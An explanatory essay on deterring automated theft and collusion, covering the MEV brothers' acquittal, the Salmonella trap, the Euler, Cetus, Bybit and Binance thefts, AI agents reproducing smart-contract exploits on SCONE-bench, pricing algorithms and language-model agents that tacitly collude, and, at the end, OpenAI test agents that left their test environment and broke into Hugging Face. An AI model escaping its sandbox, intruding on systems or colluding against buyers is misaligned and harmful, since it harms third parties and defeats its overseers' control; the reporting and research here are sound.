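The indictment of May 2024 charged both brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors later added a charge of conspiracy to receive stolen property. The brothers argued that they could not have known such conduct might be criminal, because no court had dealt with anything like it. In July 2025 Judge Jessica Clarke refused to dismiss the case on that ground, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025) reported.

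The trial lasted three weeks. Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 because the jurors could not agree after three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). In one note to the judge, the jurors wrote that some of them had cried and many had not slept. Prosecutors asked for a new trial to begin as early as February 2026, while the brothers asked for an acquittal.

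On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted them of all charges. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing the person who receives it, and she found none. Putting a lure in the public queue did not promise anyone that it would end up in a block. The false header did not affect the relay's behaviour, because the relay never read the false fields. She wrote that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). She added that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked.

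The judge's reasoning about the header matters for any dealings between programs. If the relay had checked the two fields, it would have rejected the header and the exploit would have failed. Because it didn't check them, the false values deceived nobody. By this reasoning, giving a program invalid data can hardly ever be fraud, because the program either catches the error or ignores it. A forged credential that passes a check is different, because it changes what the program does next. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and another court might consider what the signature as a whole conveyed instead of the two fields alone.

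Punishment therefore failed at an unusual stage, after investigators had detected the taking and identified the people responsible. The government was willing to act but could not show that the conduct was a crime it had charged. The brothers still spent two and a half years under threat of prison and had to pay for a defence, but the expected penalty for the next person who finds such a flaw is lower than it looked in 2024.

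### Salmonella

Some traders had already acted against sandwich bots on their own. In 2021 one of them created a token called Salmonella, which looked like any other token on Ethereum. But when anyone except the specified owner traded it, its code gave them only 10 percent of what they were due, while the token's records suggested they had received everything. The trader opened a pool for Salmonella and sent out purchases as bait. Bots bought the token to sandwich these purchases, but couldn't complete the sale and were left holding it. The defence brief cites a press report that put the trader's profit at $250,000.

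Unlike ordinary retaliation, Salmonella took effect during the attack, and the attacker triggered it, so its creator never had to find out who ran the bots. The code couldn't distinguish a sandwich bot from an honest buyer and would have short-changed both. It caught mainly bots because the bait attracted them and few others had any reason to buy an unknown token at that moment.

Unlike slashing, this penalty also grows with the size of the raid, because a bot loses most or all of what it puts in. The bot in the table risks $10,000 to make $1,803. If a trap costs it the full $10,000, sandwiching stops being profitable once traps make up more than about 15 percent of its opportunities. The bot that risks $900,000 to make $9,900 would lose about $853,000 in the reversal described earlier, so one trap in 87 opportunities would wipe out its profit.

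But traps like this can catch only bots that fail to check what they are buying, and they make money for whoever sets them. One of Salmonella's victims, itself a sandwich trader, built a similar trap and caught many more bots. The trader behind Salmonella wanted to show novices the dangers of the mempool, and said the bots had intended to take all his money. Salmonella did not end sandwich trading, and two years later bots were still willing to stake $25 million on eight lures.

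### Is it theft to take from a predatory bot?

The defence cited Salmonella, which people in the industry had discussed openly, some with admiration, and which does not appear to have led to any prosecution. As of late 2024, the government had not prosecuted anyone for sandwich trades on Ethereum either, though it had brought cases over comparable conduct in traditional markets. The brothers' lawyers asked why the first prosecution should protect the bots' operators, who had meant to profit at the brothers' expense.

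They also argued that nobody had taken the bots' money in the ordinary sense, because the bots had sold it into public pools through their own trades, without dealing with the brothers, and kept no claim to it afterwards. The software was open for anyone to read, and its rules were changing quickly, with at least thirteen releases of MEV-Boost by the end of 2024. The brief argued only that the indictment named no rule the brothers had broken, and expressly declined to argue that whatever the code permits is legal.

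Coin Center went further, arguing that honesty for validators means following the mathematical rules of the protocol, and that slashing is the one penalty the community has agreed on for breaking them. It said people would be afraid to become validators if prosecutors could add unwritten duties. But its brief says both that the brothers broke no consensus rule and that the network slashed their validator for breaking one. And a penalty of $1,800 can be sufficient only if its purpose is to protect the ledger, because it is too small to protect $25 million of other people's money.

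Prosecutors replied that the brothers had posed as an honest validator to see private transactions. The bots had agreed to trade in a particular order, and the brothers used a false signature to obtain the block's contents, then changed that order. On this account, it doesn't matter that the bots were predatory. Ordinary law also protects a thief's property from theft, partly because otherwise any raider could justify a theft by accusing its victim. Prosecutors took the hidden companies and the refusal to return the money as signs that the brothers knew they were doing wrong. The defence answered that a validator is only code and cannot pose as anything.

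The comparison with Salmonella helps the brothers less than their lawyers suggested. Salmonella's trap was in the token itself, so a bot could have found it by checking the token before buying. The brothers got around the secrecy the bots relied on and changed the transactions after the bots had committed to them. The flaw in the relay was also open to inspection, but finding it would have required examining someone else's software. The bots' operators had not consented to the taking, which is a good reason to call it a raid, but that does not make it wire fraud. Theft was not among the charges, so the court never had to decide whether the money was stolen.

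## Thefts from automated lending protocols, and why some of the money came back

A lending protocol is a program on a blockchain that takes deposits and lends them to anyone who puts up enough collateral, with no staff approving loans. One of them, Euler Finance, lost about $197 million in March 2023 and recovered nearly all of it within three weeks. Few victims do so well. They usually learn the thief's blockchain address within minutes because the ledger is public, but finding the person behind it is harder, and even a name helps little if no court or police force can reach them. Victims can sometimes recover the money even when they can't reach the thief.

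### Loans that last for one transaction

A blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and it is atomic, so either every step takes effect or none does. This makes flash loans possible. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes these as loans that the borrower must take out and repay within one transaction.

Suppose one exchange sells a token for $1.00 and another buys it for $1.02. A trader with almost no money can borrow $1 million, buy on the first exchange, sell on the second, repay the loan and keep up to $20,000 before fees. If the second price has dropped and the trader cannot repay, the whole transaction fails and the lender still has its $1 million. The lender therefore doesn't need collateral or the borrower's name.

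A thief can use a flash loan to put the borrowing, the attack and the repayment into one transaction. The ledger never shows that transaction partly complete, so the victim can block the attack beforehand or respond afterwards but cannot interrupt it. A failed attempt costs little more than a processing fee. Punishment is a poor deterrent here because flash loans let thieves with nothing to lose go after enormous sums. The early attacks were clumsy. Qin and colleagues calculated that two attackers in February 2020 could have made $829,500 (2.37 times what they took) and $1.1 million (1.73 times) by choosing their amounts better.

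### Three weeks of bargaining over Euler

Euler had paid for more security audits than most protocols and offered $1 million to anyone who reported a critical bug. According to its founder's account, published by Euler Labs, a fix for a smaller flaw introduced the one that allowed the theft. The auditor that reviewed the fix overlooked a missing check, even though it was also insuring the protocol for $10 million.

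The thefts took about twenty minutes because they were spread over several transactions. The first, at 8:50:59 UTC on 13 March, took $8.8 million, and the next came at 8:56:35. Nobody could have interrupted either transaction, but a safeguard that paused the protocol after an abnormal loss would have had more than five minutes to protect the remaining $188 million.

Euler then negotiated with the thief, at first through public messages attached to transactions.

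| Date in 2023 | Euler | The thief |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Asks whether the thief is open to talking | Sends 100 ether to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from |
| 14 March | Threatens a $1 million reward for information leading to an arrest unless 90 percent comes back within a day | Does not reply |
| 15 March | Offers to halt its investigations in return for 90 percent | Does not reply |
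| 16–17 March | Continues investigating | Sends 1,000 more ether to Tornado Cash, 100 to a victim who had pleaded for his savings, and 100 to an address linked to North Korean hackers |
| 18 March | Repeats the offer | Returns 3,000 ether, worth $5.3 million |
| 20–22 March | Proposes private talks | Denies wanting to keep the money and starts to email |
| 25 March | Rejects a confusing series of new demands | Returns 51,000 ether, worth about $90 million |
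| 27–28 March | Presses for everything, having withdrawn the offer of 10 percent | Apologises, with about 84 percent now returned |
| 3 April | Refuses any further delay | Returns the rest |

The returned assets were worth more than when they were stolen because the price of ether had risen. Euler Labs valued them at about $240 million, while The Defiant's *Euler Hacker Was ‘Just a Regular Guy’* put the figure at almost $230 million. About 1,300 ether, roughly 1 percent of the stolen funds, had gone to Tornado Cash, the North Korean address and the refunded victim, and was never returned.

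The bounty explains little of why the money came back. The thief could have kept about $20 million by accepting the early offer, but gave back nearly everything, part of it after the offer had lapsed. Bounties may have mattered more elsewhere. Blockworks' *Bribing Hackers Seems to Work* reports that two other protocols, Sentiment and Allbridge, recovered part of their money in 2023, and partly credits negotiated bounties.

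Fear of being caught fits the evidence better. The Daily Hodl reported that Euler said it had significant leads within 24 hours, and on 28 March the thief wrote that the delay was due to concern for his own safety. Euler Labs says he later indicated privately that the reward for information had influenced him. But Euler Labs keeps its methods secret and has an interest in presenting the recovery as its own achievement.

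*How an elite team pressured a hacker to return $200 million* (Roberts, 2023) gives a more colourful account from an unnamed source. In this account, Euler's allies convinced the thief, partly by bluffing, that he had angered powerful people who could get the police in Russia, where he was living, to arrest him.

The man who claims to be the thief tells it differently. Federico Jaime, a 20-year-old Argentinian, said he had always intended to return the money, according to DL News' *A 20-year-old Argentinian behind the $200m Euler hack*. The outlet could not verify that he was the main thief, although messages from the thief's address had pointed to his social media accounts. If he was, Roberts's source may have been wrong about Russia. His story of good intentions is hard to believe, because the thief had swapped most of the loot into other currencies at a heavy loss and begun laundering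 it within two hours. (Jaime was speaking from a French jail, where he said he was being held over €200,000 in cash, a matter he called separate.)

He also said that an accomplice had tried to inform on him. On 25 March, one of the addresses holding the stolen funds offered Euler information about the hacker, first for 15 percent and then for 10. Euler Labs thought this was a bluff by a single thief. If the offer was real, the reward had turned the thieves against each other, which could not happen with a thief acting alone.

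The thief probably gave up because he believed that investigators were closing in. It is less clear whether they were, since for a while their most promising suspect was innocent. The suspect was the victim who had received 100 ether, a developer who had worked on another lending protocol and knew Euler's code. When a news outlet asked whether he was the hacker, he denied it. He also sent Euler the 12 ether he had received beyond his loss. A program that retaliated against him because of the payment and his knowledge of the code would have punished one of the people it was meant to protect.

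Such bargains are good for the victims but weak as a deterrent. Suppose a thief takes $200 million and has an 80 percent chance of being identified, in which case he returns 90 percent of it in exchange for being left alone. The theft is worth 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 20 = $56 million to him on average. Even if he must return everything when identified, the theft is still worth $40 million on average. He has no reason to abstain unless somebody outside the bargain, such as a prosecutor, might still punish him.

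### Bots that rob the robber

The first $8.8 million taken from Euler went to a bot, whose owner said this was an accident. Many bots copy any profitable transaction they see in the public queue and try to get their own version processed first, and this one had copied the theft.

Because the theft is atomic, nobody can respond while it is happening, but defenders can sometimes act just before it, while the transaction waits in the queue. Ethereum's blocks are 12 seconds apart, and existing bots can build a counter-exploit in under 100 milliseconds, according to *BACKRUNNER* (2024). In *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023) built a tool that does this and found that within one year it could have imitated 13 known attacks on Ethereum and 22 on the BSC blockchain. They suggest that validators could use it to stop thefts.

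Some owners of these bots give the money back. In July 2023, while thieves were draining Curve, an exchange run by a program, a trader known only as c0ffeebabe.eth took $5.4 million before they could and returned it, though Fortune (2023) suggests this might have been luck. But the bot that copied the Euler attack had copied the thief's code so closely that the money could only go to the thief's address, and the bot's owner sent it there with an apology. Investigators also lost time working out whether the thief owned the bot.

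Copying an attack doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, but it gives the stolen money to the bot's owner, who may be just as anonymous. A validator at least has a small deposit to lose. Thieves can also avoid being copied by sending their transactions through private channels, as the sandwich bots did. Because the Euler thief didn't do this, Euler Labs concluded that he was unlikely to be a state or an organised gang.

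### Cetus and the vote to take the money back

On 22 May 2025 a thief took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange run by a program on the Sui blockchain. The thief quickly moved about $60 million to Ethereum, according to Analytics Insight's *Sui Validators Approve Cetus Recovery Plan to Unlock $162M in Frozen Funds*. Sui's validators froze the other $162 million before the thief could move it, and to do so they only needed to know which two accounts held it.

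Cetus could not simply take back the frozen money, because moving money normally requires the account holder's signature. It asked for a change to Sui's software that would let a designated address act as the thief's two accounts, for one specified transaction each. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, organised a vote among the validators, weighted by the currency staked with each. Approval required votes from more than half of the stake, with more stake in favour than against. The foundation excluded its own stake. Voting opened on 27 May and ended two days later with 90.9 percent of the stake in favour. The money went to a wallet that requires four of six keys, with two each held by Cetus, the foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec. Cetus planned to cover the remaining losses from its own funds and a loan from the foundation.

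The objection is that validators who can empty a thief's account without the owner's signature can do the same to anyone's. The change worked for only two transactions, but a later vote could approve another against someone the majority merely disliked or wrongly suspected. Now that everyone knows the power exists, a government could also press validators to use it. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares the decision to an earlier one on Ethereum, where a vote to restore money stolen from the DAO, an early investment fund, split the community.

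In defence of the confiscation, the vote was public and the margin was huge, and refusing would have left $162 million with the thief or locked away for good. The objection is stronger when people disagree about whether a theft took place. After the brothers who took $25 million from trading bots were indicted, the court needed more than two years to decide that prosecutors had not proved fraud. Validators voting within a week could easily have confiscated the money before then. The freeze is also harder to control than the confiscation, because it is only useful if it happens before there is time for a vote.

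The freeze cut the thief's gain by 73 percent, but the remaining $60 million still made the theft worthwhile for someone who faced no personal penalty. Freezing funds also relies on the thief being slow. Jakobson notes that this thief did not exchange the stolen money quickly enough, a mistake a program could avoid by moving the money as soon as it arrived.

### Bybit, Binance and a thief nobody can arrest

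The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 after attackers tampered with the software its staff used to approve transfers. Employees noticed only after the money was gone, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Researchers reported finding the first addresses linked to the theft within 18 minutes, according to the security company Hacken. Only five days after the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed it to North Korea, published about fifty addresses and asked exchanges to block money coming from them.

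By then the hackers had spread some of the stolen money over thousands of addresses. Two months after the theft, 69 percent of it (nearly $1 billion) was still traceable, 28 percent could no longer be traced, and only 4 percent was frozen, according to Bitcoinist's *Only 3.84% Of $1.4 Billion In Hacked Crypto Frozen, ByBit CEO Reveals*. Bybit (2026) reported in August that $48.4 million had been recovered and just over $30.5 million more was frozen, together about 5 percent of the loss.

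Bybit has also sued North Korea in an American court. North Korea has little reason to pay, but the court's order also forbids the unidentified people who now hold the stolen money from moving it. German authorities have shut down eXch, an exchange without identity checks that had handled about $200 million of that money, so the law may be able to reach launderers even when it can't reach the thieves.

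Naming the culprit did not prevent the next theft. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and within days the FBI blamed the same North Korean group, as Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reports. President Trump publicly doubted the finding, which made retaliation look even less likely.

The money was easier to reach this time. By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026). That is almost half of the loss, compared with a twentieth in the Bybit theft.

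The type of loot probably accounts for much of the difference. Bybit lost mostly ether, which no company controls. Binance's losses included stablecoins, whose issuers can freeze them. Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million, according to The Paypers' *Binance hit by USD 6.3 bln hack tied to North Korea* (2026). Thieves know that issuers can do this, which is one reason to convert loot quickly. The FBI saw the Binance hackers converting what they had taken into ether.

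Most of the frozen money has yet to reach Binance. Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* describes how the first $27.8 million came back when a stablecoin's issuer moved it out of the hackers' wallet without their consent. Binance had already obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi. The objection to the Cetus vote applies here too, except that the power to move the money belongs to a single company, which a court can at least hold to account.

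### What an AI agent earns by searching for flaws

Finding a flaw to exploit takes a human thief skill and time. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit flaws. It uses smart contracts, which are programs that run on blockchains, because a simulated theft from one can be valued in dollars.

| Contracts tested | Number | Result | Simulated takings |
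|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited between 2020 and 2025 | 405 | 207 exploits reproduced | $550.1 million |
| Those exploited after March 2025 | 34 | 19 exploits reproduced | $4.6 million |
| New, with no known flaw | 2,849 | 2 new flaws found | $3,694 |

The first row, from Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Shows AI Agents Can Autonomously Execute Lucrative Smart-Contract Exploits*, combines the results of ten models, which may have seen descriptions of the older thefts in training. The 34 later contracts are a fairer test because, as CyberInsider explains, those thefts happened too recently for descriptions of them to be in the training data. But the agents were still working on contracts that somebody had already robbed.

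The third test, the closest to what an attacker would face, was barely profitable. OpenAI's GPT-5 took $3,694 at a cost of $3,476, a net gain of $109 per flaw, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*. Checking a contract cost $1.22 on average and brought in about $1.30.

On those figures, even a small expected penalty would make the search unprofitable. But if searching cost half as much, the net gain per flaw would rise from $109 to nearly $1,000. And once an agent has found a flaw, it has already paid for the search, so the expected penalty has to exceed the full $1,847 that an average flaw yielded. Few victims would pay to investigate a theft of that size. The models in the test date from 2025, so current ones can probably find more flaws.

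Owners can run the same search on their own contracts before anyone deposits money. The July 2026 paper *Beyond Detection* describes a system of AI agents that build and simulate attacks on smart contracts. An owner can use a working demonstration to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Checking costs around a dollar per contract, far less than tracing a thief. A clean result doesn't guarantee that a contract is safe, since an auditor with $10 million at stake missed Euler's flaw.

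## Pricing algorithms, where fast retaliation works

In the early 1990s American airlines began using a computer system that let them change fares quickly and monitor their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped them keep fares high, which cost passengers up to $2 billion (Friedman and Oprea, *A Continuous Dilemma*, 2012). An airline had little to gain from cutting a fare because it could expect the others to match the cut almost at once.

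The threat of retaliation deterred sellers from undercutting each other, which kept prices high at buyers' expense. Undercutting a rival is not theft, because no seller owns its customers and competition law exists to encourage sellers to compete for them. But the punishment works in the same way as retaliation for theft, and pricing shows what it can achieve when every move is public and everyone knows who made it.

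### How quickly people can respond

Friedman and Oprea tested how reaction time affected students' play in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each pair played for 60 seconds. If both players cooperated for the full minute, each earned 10 points. A player who defected against a cooperator earned at a rate of 14 or 18 points per minute while the cooperator earned nothing, and if both defected, each earned at a rate of 4 or 8.

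Some pairs could switch at any moment and saw each other's choices immediately. Others played eight rounds of 7.5 seconds and learned each other's choices only at the end of each round. A third group made a single choice for the whole minute. The table shows the share of time that the median pair spent in mutual cooperation, once players had some experience.

| Lone defector earns | Both earn if both defect | Switching at any time | Eight rounds | One choice |
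|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

When players could switch at any time, they typically answered a defection within about 0.6 seconds. Most defections before the last ten seconds were brief, and in 82 percent of cases the defector returned to cooperation first. Cooperation usually collapsed only in the final three seconds, when there was too little time for punishment to matter.

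In further sessions with payoffs of 18 and 4, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of rounds from 2 to 60. Cooperation never got going with two or four rounds. As the rounds got shorter, it rose almost in proportion to the cut in reaction time, and with sixty rounds of one second each it came close to the level of continuous play. Their formula for the share of time spent cooperating is

1 − √2 × xτ / (10 − y),

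where x is the lone defector's payoff, y is the payoff from mutual defection and τ is the reaction time as a fraction of the period. For these payoffs, each extra second of delay lowers the predicted share by about 7 percentage points. The formula fits the data well, but it comes from one of many possible equilibria, and the strategies it allows were chosen partly because players had used them in the first sessions.

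Punishment worked even though the players were anonymous and changed partners every minute. Each player had only one partner at a time, so they knew that any defection was their partner's and could immediately reduce that person's earnings.

### A worked example of reaction time

Suppose two sellers each earn $10 an hour at a high price. If one undercuts, it earns $18 an hour until the other responds. A ten-hour price war follows, in which both earn $4 an hour, and then both return to the high price. The undercutter gains $8 for every hour before the response and loses $6 for every hour of the war.

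| Rival responds after | Gain before the response | Loss in the price war | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $192 | $60 | +$132 |
| 8 hours | $64 | $60 | +$4 |
| 1 hour | $8 | $60 | −$52 |
| 1 minute | $0.13 | $60 | −$59.87 |

Undercutting is unprofitable if the rival can respond within seven and a half hours. A fast rival can also deter it with a short price war, which only has to last a third longer than the reaction time. If the rival responds in a minute, an 80-second price war is enough.

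Fast retaliation against undercutting depends on the gain building up gradually. If the undercutter could sell a year's supply in the first minute, a response in the second minute would come too late to reduce its gain. A thief who empties a lending protocol in one transaction has the whole gain before anyone can respond, and so does a trader who wins a microsecond race for an outdated price. The sellers also stay in business under the same name, so they have future earnings to lose.

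### Programs that learn to punish

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. Two firms with equal costs sell similar products and repeatedly set their prices at the same time. Each program chooses from 15 prices and remembers only what both firms charged in the previous period.

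The programs use Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price in each situation. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible next prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

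Here α is the learning rate, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the weight on future profit. At first the programs choose prices at random. Over time they experiment less and choose the price with the highest estimate more often. They cannot communicate and are not told to cooperate.

Across 1,000 runs of the main experiment, average profits ended up 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to what a perfect cartel would earn. With other settings for learning and experimentation, the figure was between 70 and 90 percent.

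High prices alone are not proof of punishment, because the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices is profitable. So once prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both carry on as they had learned. The other program cut its own price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, it dropped its price to about 1.54, a 13 percent drop, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. The first program also kept its price low in that period, as if it had learned to expect the response. Prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods.

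The forced price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and on average it lowered the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent. After small forced cuts, both programs set even lower prices in the next period. This makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as a market drifting back to its resting point. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs gave little weight to future profit or had no memory of past prices.

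None of the programs learned to answer a price cut with a permanent price war, a threat that many theoretical models rely on. Programs that experiment will sooner or later cut a price by accident, and both would then be stuck in a permanent war. A short punishment after such a mistake reduces their profits much less.

### Slow learning and simple markets

With middling settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. One objection is therefore that they learn far too slowly to matter. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier and that firms can train their programs in simulations. The second reply is only partly convincing, because each pair of programs developed its own way of coordinating. When trained programs were given new partners, the extra profit fell from 85 percent of the cartel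 level to about 20 percent, though it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

The market is also much simpler than a real one. The figure was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. Unequal costs and random changes in demand reduced the figure only moderately. The most damaging change was adding a competitor that entered and left at random. This brought the figure below 60 percent, made punishments milder and made a sizeable share of price cuts profitable. Punishment may therefore work less well among software agents, which can come and go easily. Calvano and colleagues mostly tested these complications one at a time, so their combined effect could be larger.

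Results may also depend on how a program learns, as Asker, Fershtman and Pakes argued in 2021. *Algorithmic Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, attributes the difference in results to how the programs explore, and argues that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

The objection about slow learning is weaker for language models because they are already trained when deployed. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and concern about price wars appeared to contribute to these results.

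Language models can also avoid competing by dividing markets between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms run by language models sold several goods. Each firm specialised in certain goods, although the firms could not talk to each other directly. The paper also cites work by Affonso (2026) in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of buyers' AI agents. Most of these experiments involve similar models competing with each other, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which the models differ.

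### German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must disclose their prices, which lets each station's software track rivals' prices. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but there is no public list of the stations that bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for sudden changes in stations' behaviour to infer which ones had started using it.

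Two of the researchers explain the method in an article of the same name (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four habits changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed prices, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to the weather. About a fifth of stations met this test. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption by the rest of its brand.

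Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent. (An earlier version of the study had lower figures, 9 percent overall and 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopted.) In markets where all had adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This is consistent with quick punishment discouraging price cuts.

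The study infers both adoption and motive from prices, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software firms. Stations might also have bought the same program, which could coordinate their prices centrally. Buyers have little legal protection either way, because competition law mainly targets agreements, and a firm that installs pricing software on its own has not made an agreement. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulated markets to see whether they punish price cuts, much as Calvano and colleagues did.

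### When one seller reprices faster than the rest

Prices can rise even without any punishment. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) followed the prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two changed them weekly. When a weekly retailer changed a price, the fastest retailers made additional changes to their prices for the same product over the next three days. The daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one for identical products, and the weekly ones charged about 30 percent more.

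Fast responses to price cuts can keep prices higher, as a simple example shows. Suppose each of two shops sells 12 − p + 0.8r units when it charges p and its rival charges r, and neither has any costs. If both set prices at the same time, each charges $10 and earns $100. Now suppose one shop sets its price for the week and the other can respond at once with the price that earns it the most. For every dollar the slow shop takes off its price, the fast shop takes off 40 cents, so a price cut wins the slow shop fewer customers than it would if its rival couldn't respond. The slow shop does best by charging $12.35, and the fast one then charges $10.94. The slow shop earns about $104 and the fast one about $120.

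Both shops earn more and all buyers pay more. The fast shop is just choosing its most profitable price each time, not punishing anyone, and the slow shop plans around that. In a 2021 version of their paper, Brown and MacKay estimated that algorithmic pricing raised average prices across the five retailers by 5 percent and the retailers' profits by 10 percent, compared with a market where all five set prices at the same time. These figures come from a model fitted to the data, since nobody observed the same market without the algorithms.

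They also show that if all firms use formulas based on rivals' prices, prices can reach even cartel levels without a cycle of cheating and punishment. This could be part of what happened at the German petrol stations. A test for punishment alone would miss this kind of pricing. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which MacKay co-wrote, treats it as a separate harm that needs its own policy response.

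### Punishing everyone when cheating is hidden

All these cases depend on sellers seeing each other's prices. Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) examines what happens when they can't. In its model, firms keep prices high by limiting production. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. The price doesn't single out any firm, whereas the defender in Baliga and colleagues' model can weigh the evidence against each suspect. The firms can therefore only respond by all competing hard for a while whenever the price falls below a certain level.

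If the threat of price wars stops all cheating, every price war punishes innocent firms. The firms still have to fight these wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

With the payoffs from the reaction-time example counted by the week, a firm earns $10 for restraint, $18 for cheating and $4 during a price war. Suppose weak demand alone triggers a war after 10 percent of restrained weeks, and cheating raises that chance to 40 percent. If future weeks count as much as the present one, wars have to last at least eight weeks to deter cheating. The firms then average ten weeks of restraint between eight-week wars, and a firm's average income falls from $10 to $7.33 a week. If everyone could see who had cheated, the threat of a two-week war would be enough, and the firms would never have to carry it out.

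Collective punishment fails altogether when the evidence is weaker. Suppose cheating raises the chance of a price war only from 10 to 20 percent. Weak demand would start a war after ten weeks on average anyway, so even a permanent war costs a firm only ten weeks of the gains from restraint, or $60. Raising the risk of that loss by 10 percentage points costs the firm $6 on average, less than the $8 it gains by cheating.

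Fast reactions may also help less when punishment hits a whole group. In *Continuous time and communication in a public-goods experiment* (Oprea, Charness and Friedman, 2014), people decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. Being able to change their contributions at any time had a weaker effect than in the prisoner's dilemma. One likely reason is that a member who stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts everyone who contributed. But when participants could chat, the median participant contributed everything.

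Among software agents, the equivalent of a price war might be a service shutting out all unfamiliar accounts after a theft. This would harm honest newcomers but not a thief that had already moved its loot and had no further use for the service.

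## AI agent intrusions of 2025 and 2026: when the victims learned who did it

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. At first nobody knew whose agents they were. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had been running them in a test and did not realise that they had left the test environment and attacked another company. It discovered its role a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

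### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability. Some agents left the test environment to look for material about the exercises and inferred that Hugging Face might have it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute for four and a half days.

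Although each action was fast, the whole raid was slow enough to interrupt. On Saturday 11 July, the agents entered the systems that serve Hugging Face's users, and the company cut off the agents' access on Monday, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Several security tools had raised alerts by then. But nothing connected the alerts or gave them enough priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes, including at weekends.

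Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first made the intrusion public on 16 July. By then the company had closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told the police, none of which required knowing who the intruder was. It had concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the agents ran on. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* lists signs that pointed to AI, such as repeating steps that had already worked and following brilliant moves with pointless commands, but these signs don't identify who operated the agents.

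The agents had read five datasets whose names suggested a link to the exercises and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could not recover the copies, but it could disable the stolen credentials by replacing them.

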